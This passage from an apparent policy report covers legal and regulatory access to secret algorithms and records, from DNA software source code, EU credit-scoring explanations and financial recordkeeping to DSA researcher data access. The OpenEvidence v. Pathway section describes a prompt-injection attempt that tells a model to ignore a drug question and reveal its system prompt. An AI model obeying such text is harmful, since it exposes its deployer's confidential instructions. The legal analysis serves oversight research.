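Prosecutors in Hudson County, New Jersey, wanted to use results from TrueAllele against a defendant, Corey Pickett. TrueAllele, a program made by Cybergenetics, calculates how strongly a DNA sample points to a particular person, even when the sample contains several people's DNA. Pickett's lawyers asked for its source code before a Frye hearing, at which a judge decides whether a scientific method is accepted widely enough for a jury to hear about it. Cybergenetics objected that the code was a trade secret, and the trial judge refused the request.

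In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that decision. It found that without the code, a defendant's right to a complete defence "may be substantially compromised", LexBlog reports. It told the trial court to compel production of the code under a protective order. According to Criminal Legal News, Pickett's expert could then check whether the program's design dealt adequately with difficult samples when calculating probabilities.

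Critics of the decision told New Jersey's highest court that the appeals judges had disregarded numerous validation studies and peer-reviewed articles. Such studies are good evidence of how a program performs in the conditions they cover, but an expert who reads the code may find a mistake that appears only in other conditions. Judge Fasciale, however, limited the need for independent review to "appropriate circumstances, especially where civil liberties are on the line", as quoted in Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*.

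In 2008 the New Jersey Supreme Court required a breathalyser manufacturer to disclose its code for a defendant's review, according to McElroy Deutsch's *New Jersey Appellate Division Compels Discovery of Source Code*. However, ABA Journal's *Trade secret privilege is bad for criminal justice* reports that courts in New York, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Washington had denied defendants access to forensic source code.

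An expert would learn less from the source code of a modern AI model than from that of conventional software, because the model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights. To give the expert a comparable chance to find errors, a court might have to let them run the same version of the model with the original inputs. METR and Redwood could not do this with the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

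### The argument against a privilege

A trade secret normally gives its owner the right to sue people who acquire, use or disclose it wrongfully. A trade secret privilege lets the owner withhold relevant evidence from a court case. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argues in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that courts should not recognise this privilege in criminal cases because it is historically unfounded, harms defendants and is not needed to protect the owner. The privilege also gives owners more protection than ordinary trade secret law does. For example, it can prevent a defence lawyer from studying DNA software to contest a charge, even though the lawyer is not trying to sell a rival product.

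In most states the privilege comes from judges' decisions rather than a statute, so judges can correct the mistake themselves, as Samuelson (2017) notes in *Questioning Trade Secret Privileges in Criminal Cases*. Legislators have also considered correcting it, and Wexler (2025) records that the article was twice proposed for codification in the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act of 2021.

Developers reply that disclosure can cost them revenue or let others steal their work. Secrecy may matter more to them than it once did. A Supreme Court decision made data-driven forensic software harder to patent, and a 2016 federal law seems to have made trade secrets more valuable, according to a discussion of Wexler's article on the legal blog Written Description (2017). The blog also describes the scholar Natalie Ram's argument that companies don't need secrecy to keep innovating in this field.

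The developers' concern is reasonable, since a leak is hard to undo and every new prosecution could give another expert access to the code. But this concern better supports limiting who sees the code than letting nobody see it. *ABA Journal* adds that secrecy can hide a poor product and leave police and prosecutors relying on advertising. Companies already risk leaks in patent lawsuits, where the opponent may be a direct competitor. *Elevating Corporate Profits Over Individual Liberty* finds that courts have generally limited secrecy claims in those cases, and argues that a criminal defendant's claim to the evidence should be stronger.

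### How a protective order works

Wexler's position depends partly on courts being able to control what happens to a secret after they order its disclosure. Their usual tool is a protective order. Terms vary, but an order covering source code typically works like this:

1. One side asks for the code and explains why it matters to the case. The owner identifies what is secret and how disclosure would cause harm.
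2. The two sides negotiate the terms, and the judge decides whatever they cannot settle. In Pickett's case they could not agree on the order or on any kind of examination.
3. The owner labels the secret material. The strictest label usually limits it to outside lawyers and named experts, so even the client may not see it.
4. Each expert signs a promise to obey the order. The owner can object to someone who works for a competitor.
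5. The experts inspect the code, often on a computer without an internet connection, and may print or copy only small parts of it.
6. Lawyers file any document that reveals the secret under seal and put a redacted version on the public record. The judge may close the courtroom for some of the testimony.
7. When the case ends, everyone returns or destroys their copies. The judge can punish anyone who breaks the order.

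The owner keeps the trade secret, as it would after a confidential audit, and the challenger can choose an expert to examine the algorithm and testify about it. This is more than Loomis or the Houston teachers had.

The order mainly prevents publication. Suppose an expert discovered that a DNA program gave unreliable results whenever a sample contained four people's DNA. The expert could tell the judge, who might exclude the evidence, but could not publish the faulty code or show it to a laboratory in another state that used the same program. The redactions in the publishers' sanctions motion against OpenAI similarly withhold information from readers.

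Other auditors usually cannot reuse the work either. The next defendant would need a separate order and an expert to find the same fault again. The expert from the first case might be available but could not bring the notes. The company could also fix the program without telling the people whose cases the fault had affected. A judge can allow sharing between related cases or unseal documents later, but someone has to request it, and outsiders may not know the material exists.

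This is a serious problem for AI oversight, because much of an auditor's value comes from comparing systems and recognising faults they have seen before. Courts could reduce the problem by drafting orders that let experts report safety defects to a regulator, or publish a finding without the secret details behind it. Owners would probably object that describing a flaw can reveal how the system works. A judge could rule on that objection for each finding instead of sealing all of them in advance.

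### A credit score in Austria

The European Union's highest court has taken a different approach, in which a public body may see the secret and the person affected gets an explanation. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), the company relied on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which CK failed despite a good credit score. CK complained to the data protection authority, and a court later ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain its method. Inventa's *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring* recounts that the firm gave only a limited explanation, and that the dispute reached the EU court while Vienna's city council was enforcing the order.

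On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of how the decision was made. The court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) specifies that the explanation must enable the person to "understand and challenge" the decision. The law firm CMS's *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025) sums up the ruling as "Don't disclose the algorithm, explain it". A useful explanation might tell CK which personal details lowered the result and how different details would have changed it.

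A company that believes the requested information contains a trade secret must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) explains. That body weighs the company's interest against the individual's and decides how much the individual may see. The EU judges also ruled against an Austrian provision that generally excluded access when it would endanger a trade secret.

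This procedure would have helped in Houston, where neither the teachers nor their employer could see how SAS calculated the scores. It also spares individuals the cost of hiring an expert, but they have to trust officials who may not have the skills to examine a complicated model. The authority decides only what the person may see, and does not audit the system's accuracy. Because the right belongs to people subject to automated decisions, a researcher studying credit scoring in general could not use it directly.

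### Extracting hidden instructions from a model

Testers who cannot get a secret from its owner may be able to extract it from the model, since chatbots sometimes reveal their system prompts when users phrase a request cleverly. A central question in *OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical*, a lawsuit between two companies that make AI tools for doctors, was whether extracting a system prompt this way can be trade secret theft.

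In its February 2025 complaint, OpenEvidence accused Pathway of using stolen credentials and dozens of prompt injection attacks to copy OpenEvidence's product. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes one of the alleged messages, in which the sender asked about the side effects of the drug Dilantin, then told the model to ignore that question and asked for its system prompt. OpenEvidence considered the system prompt a trade secret and also sued for breach of contract and under the computer fraud and copyright laws.

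Trade secret law allows reverse engineering, so OpenEvidence had to show that Pathway got the prompt by improper means, such as theft or misrepresentation. In June 2025, Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that OpenEvidence had not identified a trade secret. According to JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm*, Pathway also argued that prompt injection through a public interface was lawful reverse engineering. *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection* reports that Pathway in turn accused OpenEvidence of opening accounts on Pathway's platform under false pretences to run benchmarks.

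The allegation about credentials looks like OpenEvidence's better argument. Only medical providers could use its service, and Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* reports that Pathway allegedly used a practitioner's credentials to get in. A court could treat that as misrepresentation whatever Pathway typed afterwards. The messages Pathway typed are harder to judge. If a model gives its instructions to anyone who asks, they may be too poorly protected to count as a trade secret. If the company trained the model to refuse, a trick that gets around the refusal looks more like deception, although no person was deceived. It is also unclear whether breaking a contractual ban on reverse engineering makes the method improper.

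No judge resolved these questions in Pathway's case. OpenEvidence withdrew the suit in October 2025, after the rival company Doximity bought Pathway. It kept the right to sue again and planned to pursue the allegations in its existing case against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the Doximity case had settled. No US court appears to have decided whether extracting a system prompt by querying a model is trade secret theft.

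In a prominent AI trade secret ruling in June 2026, Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI for the second time. xAI had accused OpenAI of poaching employees and encouraging them to steal code. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that Lin found that asking a new employee to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft. The decision shows that a company needs specific evidence of wrongdoing, but a researcher who queries a chatbot can't infer much from it because the case concerned hiring and alleged code theft.

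Testers who study only a model's ordinary answers probably run less risk under trade secret law, since the company shows those answers to its users. In another suit, OpenEvidence accused the defendants of asking more than 600 carefully tailored questions to imitate its model but did not claim trade secret theft, according to Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*. The legal position is less certain for a tester who extracts a system prompt to find out what a company told its model to do. US federal law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law, but that protection does not cover someone who publishes the prompt so that other researchers can check it.

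## How financial regulators gained access to private records

Financial regulators start from a stronger position than courts, which settle disputes over secret algorithms one case at a time, usually after the harm has happened. A firm that wants to trade securities, run a bank or audit listed companies accepts in advance that officials will inspect its files, and the law specifies many of the files it must keep. Regulators have still had trouble getting records, often because someone other than the regulated firm held them. Storage companies, auditors, software suppliers and a foreign government have all made access harder. A model's host can do the same when an investigator wants the logs of a business that uses AI.

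### Records held by a storage company

A broker-dealer buys and sells securities for its clients or for itself. Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires American broker-dealers to keep orders, accounts, business messages and many other records, mostly for three or six years. By the 1970s some firms were paying outside "service bureaus" to handle these records. When a firm ran short of money, a bureau might refuse to release the records until someone paid its bill, just when the SEC most needed to know what had happened to customers' money.

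The SEC added a paragraph to the rule in 1977 to prevent this. Under it, any outside company that prepares or keeps a broker-dealer's required records must file a signed undertaking with the SEC. The company acknowledges that the records belong to the broker-dealer and agrees to let officials examine them during business hours and to supply complete and accurate copies promptly. The broker-dealer remains responsible for the records.

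The rule assigns ownership because a storage company has little excuse for withholding records over a debt once it has acknowledged that they are not its property. But the acknowledgement would achieve much less without the company's accompanying promise to the SEC, since a regulator is not normally a party to a storage contract. In the refund example, the retailer's contract gave it the output, but the host had not promised anyone that it would keep or release the reasoning traces.

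The SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) describes industry complaints that cloud companies could not promise to produce records, as the original undertaking required, because their customers often encrypt the files and keep the keys. The SEC accepted this but noted that a cloud company can still block a customer's access, so it created an alternative undertaking. Under it, the cloud company still acknowledges that the records belong to the broker-dealer. It doesn't have to produce copies, but it must help officials reach the records "within its ability" and must not impede them.

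A broker-dealer can use this alternative only if it has "independent access", meaning it can open the records and give them to the SEC without any action by the cloud company. If it has to ask the cloud company to transfer or decrypt them first, the stricter undertaking from 1977 still applies.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had sent the SEC a draft undertaking that recognised the records as the broker-dealer's property "as between" the two companies. That wording leaves open whether anyone else has rights in the records, such as a client who wrote one of the emails. The SEC only needed to know that the storage company would not assert a claim itself.

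Broker-dealers previously had to store electronic records in a form that nobody could overwrite. The 2022 amendments let them instead use a system that can recreate the original of any record that someone changes or deletes. The SEC added that a contract may not let a supplier withhold or delete required records because of an unpaid bill. If a supplier does so, the broker-dealer has broken the rule and the supplier may be liable for helping.

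These provisions would be hard to apply to hidden reasoning traces. Suppose a broker-dealer runs a customer-service agent on a laboratory's model and sees only summaries of the agent's reasoning. The broker-dealer has no independent access to the full traces, so the host would have to give the stricter undertaking and acknowledge that the traces belong to the broker-dealer. A laboratory that treats the traces as its trade secret would be unlikely to let the host agree. This problem arises only if the traces are required records, and *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found that the rules do not settle whether they are.

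SIFMA's *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules for Broker-Dealers* (2025), a letter from the main US trade association for securities firms, asks the SEC to exempt all inputs to and outputs from AI tools from the rules on keeping communications. SIFMA argues that these are not communications between people. That argument is reasonable for a summary of a routine meeting, but much less so for an agent that recommends investments to a customer. SIFMA's draft would require firms to keep business messages sent to customers, so the SEC would have to clarify whether that includes messages an AI system writes.

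SIFMA also wants to abolish the undertaking for storage companies, because some cloud companies refuse to sign one. According to InvestmentNews' *SIFMA urges SEC to modernize recordkeeping rules for broker-dealers and RIAs*, SIFMA argues in its letter that the SEC has "rarely – if ever" invoked the provision. The undertaking could still be useful, since a storage company that has given up its grounds for refusing may cooperate without the SEC having to invoke it. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that the SEC had two recordkeeping proposals on its agenda for October.

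SIFMA's complaint about cost deserves more sympathy. The SEC had brought more than 90 cases over messages that firms failed to keep, with penalties of over $2.2 billion. SIFMA says these cases revealed only recordkeeping and administrative violations. A duty to keep every AI log could similarly lead to large fines for companies that failed to keep records nobody needed.

### Trading code without a subpoena

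In December 2015 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees the futures markets, sought access to trading algorithms by proposing Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT). Automated trading had already caused expensive accidents, including a 2012 coding error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. The regulation would have required many automated traders to register, limit the risks of their orders and keep a repository of their source code. Davis Polk's *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal* notes that CFTC staff could have inspected the code without a subpoena.

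A firm that receives a subpoena can object and make the agency justify its request to a judge. Under the proposal, source code would instead have been open to inspection like an ordinary business record. Trading firms saw this as a serious threat because a rival with their code could copy their strategies or anticipate their trades. Federal employees commit a crime if they disclose trade secrets without authority, but that does not protect firms against hackers. In 2017, the SEC disclosed that hackers had broken into its filing system.

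According to the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), the agency received 54 comment letters on the proposal, then another 19 after a public meeting, all of them expressing concern. In November 2016 it issued a revised version that would have required the commissioners themselves to approve a demand for code. Opposition continued, and in June 2020 the commissioners voted three to two to withdraw both versions. They also decided not to pursue any rule that would compel traders to reveal source code without a subpoena.

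Commissioner Brian Quintenz called the demand for code a "significant, and likely unconstitutional, overreach". Even Dan Berkovitz, who voted against the withdrawal, thought that parts of the proposal "may have been a bridge too far". The other dissenter, Rostin Behnam, objected that a few unpopular ideas were no reason to discard the rest of a proposal the agency had issued unanimously. The source code provision made Regulation AT much easier to attack, but it was not the only reason the proposal failed, since traders also disliked the registration requirement and the detailed risk controls.

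The dispute was over whether the CFTC had to justify each request for a firm's code first, and nobody contested that the firms owned their code. The CFTC kept its power to issue subpoenas. It could also learn a good deal from exchanges, which record the orders they receive. Officials can use those records to see what an algorithm did without reading its code. Investigators of AI agents often have no equivalent records, since an agent may act through dozens of websites and tools that keep different records or none.

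European regulators ask traders for more information than the CFTC ended up with, but they do not routinely require source code. The EU's main securities trading law, MiFID II, has applied since January 2018. The law and its detailed rules cover several questions that AI investigators struggle to answer.

| Question | What EU rules require of algorithmic traders |
|---|---|
| What is the algorithm supposed to do? | A description of the strategy, trading limits, risk controls and tests, if the regulator asks for it |
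| Which algorithm made the decision? | A code in each transaction report that identifies the algorithm responsible |
| Had anyone changed it? | A record of every material change to the software, including its date and nature, who made it and who approved it |
| What happened, and in what order? | For high-frequency traders, time-ordered records of all orders and cancellations, kept for five years |
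| Are the times accurate? | For high-frequency traders, clocks within 100 microseconds of official time |

A regulator can also ask for further information about a firm's algorithms and systems, which might include code. But most of these duties concern what the software did, how the firm tested it and when it changed, so the European rules are less likely to expose a fault in the code that has not yet affected a trade. An equivalent change record for AI models would let an auditor detect the silent updates that Abraham and Bucknall describe. With accurate timestamps, Wijk and colleagues would not have had to estimate when OpenAI's agents acted. Developers could provide both without revealing their models' weights.

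### The auditor's own notes

An investigator who can't get a company's records may seek the notes of someone who has already examined them. In the 1970s, while checking the taxes of the oil company Amerada Hess, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) found questionable payments of $7,830 from a "special disbursement account". The IRS opened a criminal investigation and demanded the files of the company's auditor, Arthur Young & Co., which included the auditor's analysis of which tax positions the IRS might successfully challenge. Amerada told the auditor not to comply.

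An appeals court protected the auditor's analysis from the IRS. It feared that if the IRS could read such papers, companies would tell their auditors less, and investors would get less reliable accounts. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984). Defenders of confidential AI audits make a very similar argument.

According to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, an auditor cannot simply accept a company's assurances. If managers withhold relevant information, the auditor has to qualify its opinion on the accounts or decline to give one, and investors will notice. The judges thought responsible managers would not risk this to hide a doubtful tax position. They also refused to give auditors' working papers the partial protection that lawyers' papers have, because the auditor of a public company, unlike a lawyer, has a duty to investors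 as well as to the client.

The decision let the IRS use an outside auditor's work regardless of who owned the papers. The Department of Justice later cited it in a dispute over tax papers that Textron had prepared itself, and the IRS won that case too. The IRS has still limited how often it asks for an auditor's tax analysis, so companies don't have to assume that every candid conversation will reach the tax authorities.

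The reasoning does not transfer easily to AI audits, because it depends on the audit being compulsory. A public company in the United States must publish audited accounts, so it cannot avoid a difficult auditor by going without an audit, as an AI developer usually can. The appeals court's fear is therefore more realistic for voluntary AI audits than it was for Amerada. If a law made AI audits compulsory and required auditors to report any refusal of access, the Supreme Court's answer would apply much better.

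### The dispute over Chinese audit papers

Arthur Young and its papers were in the United States, but a legal right to see audit papers may be of little use when they and the auditor are in another country. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), with the power to inspect auditors, including foreign firms that audited companies listed in the United States. China would not allow full inspections, citing sovereignty and state secrecy, and its rules kept audit papers inside the country.

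Chinese audit firms could not obey both the US and Chinese governments. In January 2014, an SEC judge ordered a six-month suspension for the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks because they had refused to produce audit papers. The suspension never took effect, and shares in the firms' clients continued to trade in New York. A year later, the four firms settled for $500,000 each.

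Congress put pressure on audit firms' clients after Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, admitted in 2020 that it had fabricated about $300 million in sales. Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, passed that December, a company's shares would lose access to US markets if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later reduced the limit to two years. In December 2021 the PCAOB declared that it could not fully inspect firms in mainland China or Hong Kong, which put roughly 200 companies at risk.

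The PCAOB and the Chinese authorities reached an agreement in August 2022. Under it, the PCAOB could choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting the Chinese authorities, see complete audit papers, keep the information it needed and interview the firms' staff. Inspectors could view a few sensitive items, such as personal data, but not take them away. More than 30 PCAOB staff then spent about nine weeks in Hong Kong, and in December the PCAOB announced that it had obtained full access for the first time.

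In its inspections, the PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in all four of the audits it reviewed at KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and in three of four at PwC's Hong Kong firm. High rates are common in first inspections, and eight audits are too few to judge a country's auditors. But access still mattered, because investors had relied on work like this for years without any independent check.

The United States claimed the right to inspect in 2002 but didn't obtain it in practice until 2022. The main issue was getting the Chinese government to let the inspectors in, not who owned the papers. The PCAOB needed leverage over someone who could persuade that government, and the threat to the listed companies provided it. A country that wanted to inspect a foreign AI developer's records could likewise make inspection a condition of selling there. The threat would be weaker if the developer earned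 little in that country or if users could download its models anyway.

### Audit rights in supplier contracts

The EU secures access for regulators through the contracts that financial firms sign with technology suppliers. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers, investment firms and most other regulated financial businesses. If a supplier's service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the firm, any auditor it appoints and its regulator "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit", and no other clause may undermine these rights. The supplier must also cooperate with inspections on its premises and allow copies of relevant documents that are critical to its operations.

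A small bank could probably never get such terms from a large cloud company by bargaining. But DORA requires every bank in the EU to ask for them, so a supplier that refuses will lose this business from the whole industry. The supplier still owns its software, but granting access becomes a condition of selling to banks.

If inspecting a provider for one customer could endanger another customer's data, the parties can agree on other forms of assurance. EU rules also let several firms share an audit or use independent certificates, although a firm should not rely on certificates alone indefinitely for important functions. A bank may therefore receive a certificate and a shared report more often than it inspects the provider on site.

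DORA sets additional rules for suppliers on which much of the financial system depends. In November 2025, European authorities named the first 19 critical suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. European supervisors can inspect these suppliers directly and request their documents. A supplier that obstructs this faces daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The penalties do more to secure access than to compel improvements, because suppliers have more freedom to disagree with the supervisors' recommendations.

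DORA has no exception for generative AI. If a bank runs an important service on a model in the cloud, the audit clause should cover the host, and supplementary rules extend similar rights over subcontractors that support the service. An auditor could ask for the bank's logs, access controls and records of outages. The clause probably doesn't cover the model's weights or training data, because DORA is mainly about keeping technology secure and running. A chatbot that regularly gives customers bad advice might not cause the kind of failure DORA was written to prevent. The bank would also have to negotiate how long the host keeps reasoning traces.

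### Models bought from vendors

US bank regulators have dealt with secret models by telling banks how to manage them. For fifteen years, their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, shaped how banks tested credit scores, risk estimates and other models. In April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which they expect to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

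The guidance acknowledges that a vendor may not give the bank the code, data or methods behind a model. The bank should still try to understand the model's design, development data and performance, and then compare its predictions with what happened. A bank that buys credit scores calculated with a secret formula can check how many borrowers in each score band repaid their loans. Houston's school district made no such effort to check its teachers' scores. Comparing predictions with outcomes works only when the outcomes eventually become known and the bank has kept the predictions.

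The guidance gives a bank no right to anything the vendor refuses to share. It sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or unsafe practices. A large bank could use the guidance to press a vendor for documents, but the vendor can refuse and would lose only the sale.

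Generative AI and AI agents fall outside the new guidance because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance covers other kinds of AI, such as machine-learning models that predict defaults. Banks should rely on their general risk management to choose controls for anything the guidance leaves out. An opinion article in American Banker criticized this approach for leaving bankers to work out many of the hard questions about AI agents on their own. The agencies plan to ask the public for information on managing the risks of AI models, including generative ones, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*.

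The exclusion is defensible as a temporary measure because the guidance defines a model as a method that turns data into numerical estimates, and many of its tests make little sense for a system that writes letters or carries out tasks. But the exclusion means a US bank now has more specific federal advice on checking a conventional credit score than on checking an agent that talks to borrowers and changes their accounts.

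### How far finance resembles AI

The strongest financial regulators can take away something a firm needs. A broker-dealer that refuses to open its books can lose its registration, and the Chinese companies could have lost their American listings. AI developers mostly don't need a licence to release a model, so a regulator that wants the same access must rely on fines, court orders, or rules for the developer's customers. Bank supervisors could enforce such rules on banks, but a retailer that uses an AI agent to handle refunds has no comparable supervisor.

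Financial records are also fairly standard. An order record has a price, a quantity, a time and a customer, and examiners can tell if one is missing. AI logs vary between companies, so a law requiring companies to keep them would have to specify what they must contain before an examiner could judge whether a company had complied.

Even with strong inspection powers and standard records, oversight depends on examiners who use them well. The SEC's inspector general reported in 2009 that staff had conducted three examinations and two investigations related to Bernard Madoff's firm over sixteen years. Staff had the power to inspect Madoff's records, which he had invented, but they never verified his trades with an independent third party. Doing so would have exposed the trades as fictitious. Dai and colleagues' experiments with altered agent logs point to the same remedy, a second copy that the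 suspect does not control.

Secrecy makes firms more willing to accept these examinations, and federal law punishes bank examiners who leak what they learn. Confidential information still leaks sometimes. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges, including that it had used stolen information about which of its audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Some of that information had come from PCAOB staff, including people who later joined KPMG. No similar statute punishes leaks by the METR evaluators whom Anthropic has compared to bank examiners.

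The same secrecy keeps most of the evidence from the public. Investors can see a company's audited accounts but not its auditor's working papers. When the PCAOB publishes an inspection report, it does not name the companies whose audits were deficient. It also withholds its criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls if the firm fixes the problems within a year. A bank usually may not publish its own examination report, even a favourable one.

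Researchers have found it hard to use even the records that regulators already hold. The CFTC brought in visiting academics to study its trading data, and some wrote papers on high-speed trading. The exchange operator CME Group complained that published papers had drawn on confidential information about its customers' trades, and the agency suspended the programme around the end of 2012. The CFTC could still examine the data itself, but outside economists lost one of the few ways to study how automated traders behaved.

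## How a legal right to platform data has worked for researchers

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law, gives outside researchers a legal right to data held by the largest online platforms. The CFTC's visiting academics had no such right to the trading data they studied. Legislators wrote the DSA mainly with social media, online shops and search engines in mind, but it now covers some AI services too.

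The law followed disputes in which platforms shut researchers out. In 2021, for example, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising. It also threatened the German research group AlgorithmWatch, according to *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026). Voluntary access has shrunk further since the law passed. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) reports that Twitter, now X, withdrew its free research API in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024.

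### Public and non-public data

Article 40 applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and only to research on "systemic risks" there. These risks include illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, children and mental well-being (European Commission, 2025).

Article 40(12), which has applied since 2023, covers data that anyone can see on the service, such as public posts. Researchers apply directly to the platform, which must give them access without undue delay. They must be independent of commercial interests and able to keep the data secure, but they don't need to belong to a university. Platforms mostly provide this data through research interfaces, which let approved researchers search for posts in bulk.

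Article 40(4) covers data that the public cannot see. Examples from the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, include histories of personalised recommendations and internal documents. A national regulator, not the platform, decides who gets this data. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, declare that they have no commercial interest in the project and promise to publish their results free of charge. These conditions would probably rule out most commercial auditing firms. Nobody could use Article 40(4) in practice until the detailed rules took effect in late October 2025.

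### X's fine and its promises

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission, which enforces these duties, fined X €120 million. Part of the fine was for misleading users with the "blue checkmark" on certified accounts (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*), and €40 million was for failing to give researchers access to public data.

Most of what outsiders know about the Commission's reasoning comes from a partly redacted copy of the decision. Republicans on a US House committee published it in January 2026 and said they had obtained it by subpoena. According to Marsh and Seiling, the decision describes how X approved no applications in the first five months and had only three part-time employees assessing them. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. X rejected researchers because they lived outside the EU or had no institutional affiliation,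 although Article 40(12) doesn't require them to live in the EU or belong to an institution. X also sold equivalent access to anyone who would pay $5,000 a month, so it could not easily argue that the data was too sensitive to share with researchers.

X's terms also banned scraping, the automated collection of data from web pages. The Commission found that such a ban was "in direct contradiction with" Article 40(12), and that eligible researchers do not need a platform's permission to scrape. It treated the clause itself as a breach of the law instead of asking the company for a safe harbor. AI developers' terms restrict outside testing in similar ways, so the decision is a useful precedent for critics of those terms.

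In July 2026 X promised to screen applicants more fairly, decide faster and charge nothing. It also agreed to state in its terms that eligible researchers are not contractually prohibited from scraping public data. The European Commission, in *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), called the measures "an important step". But the board of national regulators that advises the Commission found the plan inadequate overall, according to MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026). X has six months to carry out the plan.

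X has promised to stop forbidding scraping in its contract but has not agreed to allow it, as Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) point out in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*. X would then find it hard to sue an eligible researcher for breach of contract, but it could still block the researcher's IP address, hide posts behind a login page or limit how many pages an account can load. A blocked researcher would have to contact X and prove eligibility, and might miss the last weeks of an election campaign while waiting for an answer. X could also bring a claim that doesn't depend on its terms, as it did when it accused Bright Data of trespass. If X actually allowed scraping, it would register approved researchers' accounts or IP addresses and let their software through.

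X must also pay for an outside check on its progress, but Bekavac and Palmieri worry that the auditor will confirm only that X has an application form and a revised contract. They say auditors have mostly made only procedural checks like these in the DSA's yearly audits of systemic risk. X received the only critical report in the first round of those audits, then changed auditors.

X is the only company the European Commission has fined over Article 40. The Commission has also accepted commitments from the shopping platform AliExpress (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026) and has preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok broke the rules on public data.

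### What the research interfaces leave out

Approved researchers may still receive much less than ordinary users see. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, measured the difference with two automated accounts, one on Instagram during the 2024 US election campaign and one on TikTok during the 2025 German campaign. Both accounts followed political accounts and liked political posts. The researchers saved more than 4,000 posts from over 200 hours of scrolling, along with all the data the platforms sent to the browser. They then looked for the same posts in the official research interfaces.

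| What researchers could get | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the account had seen | About 75% | About 50% |
| Data fields sent with a post | 32 of 186 | 100 of 236 |
| Live streams and disappearing posts | None | None |
| Delay before new material appears | Up to 48 hours | Up to 4 days for new accounts |
| Limit on requests | 1,000 a day | 1,000 a week |

TikTok's field count comes from a comparison that other researchers made in July 2023, and Instagram's comes from a single post. Many of the missing fields may be of no interest, but the names of some missing Instagram fields suggest that they record moderation decisions, limits on sharing and whether Meta detected AI-generated content. Without them, a researcher can read a post but can't tell what the platform did about it. Similarly, someone who tests a chatbot from outside can read its answers but can't tell what its safety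 filters did.

Instagram's 50% figure is probably out of date. Meta used to leave out accounts with fewer than 25,000 followers, which had published 49.35% of the posts that the test account saw. It lowered the cutoff to 1,000 followers in November 2024 and to 100 a year later, which would exclude only 2.47% of those posts. The researchers ran their searches in 2025, after the first of these changes, and the paper does not fully explain why its overall figure still matches the old cutoff. Meta could decide how much data researchers got under the law by changing the cutoff, because the DSA doesn't define "publicly accessible".

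Deleted posts are a more lasting problem. By early March 2025, about 23% of the TikTok posts had disappeared from public view. The figure for political posts was 46%, but they made up only a tenth of the feed, so the comparison rests on a small number. Some of the missing posts had more than a million plays. Both companies also require researchers to delete their copies of posts that are no longer available. This protects people who change their minds about a post, but it destroys evidence of what the platform recommended, including posts the platform later removed for breaking its rules.

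Two accounts that seek out politics during elections are enough to show that the official data has large gaps and that researchers who rely on it would not know about them, but not to estimate what share of all posts is missing. To find the gaps, Bekavac and Mayer had to scrape the platforms and combine the results with the official data, although the companies' terms restrict both steps. Wijk and colleagues used a similar comparison to find the gaps in OpenAI's transcripts.

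### Asking for non-public data

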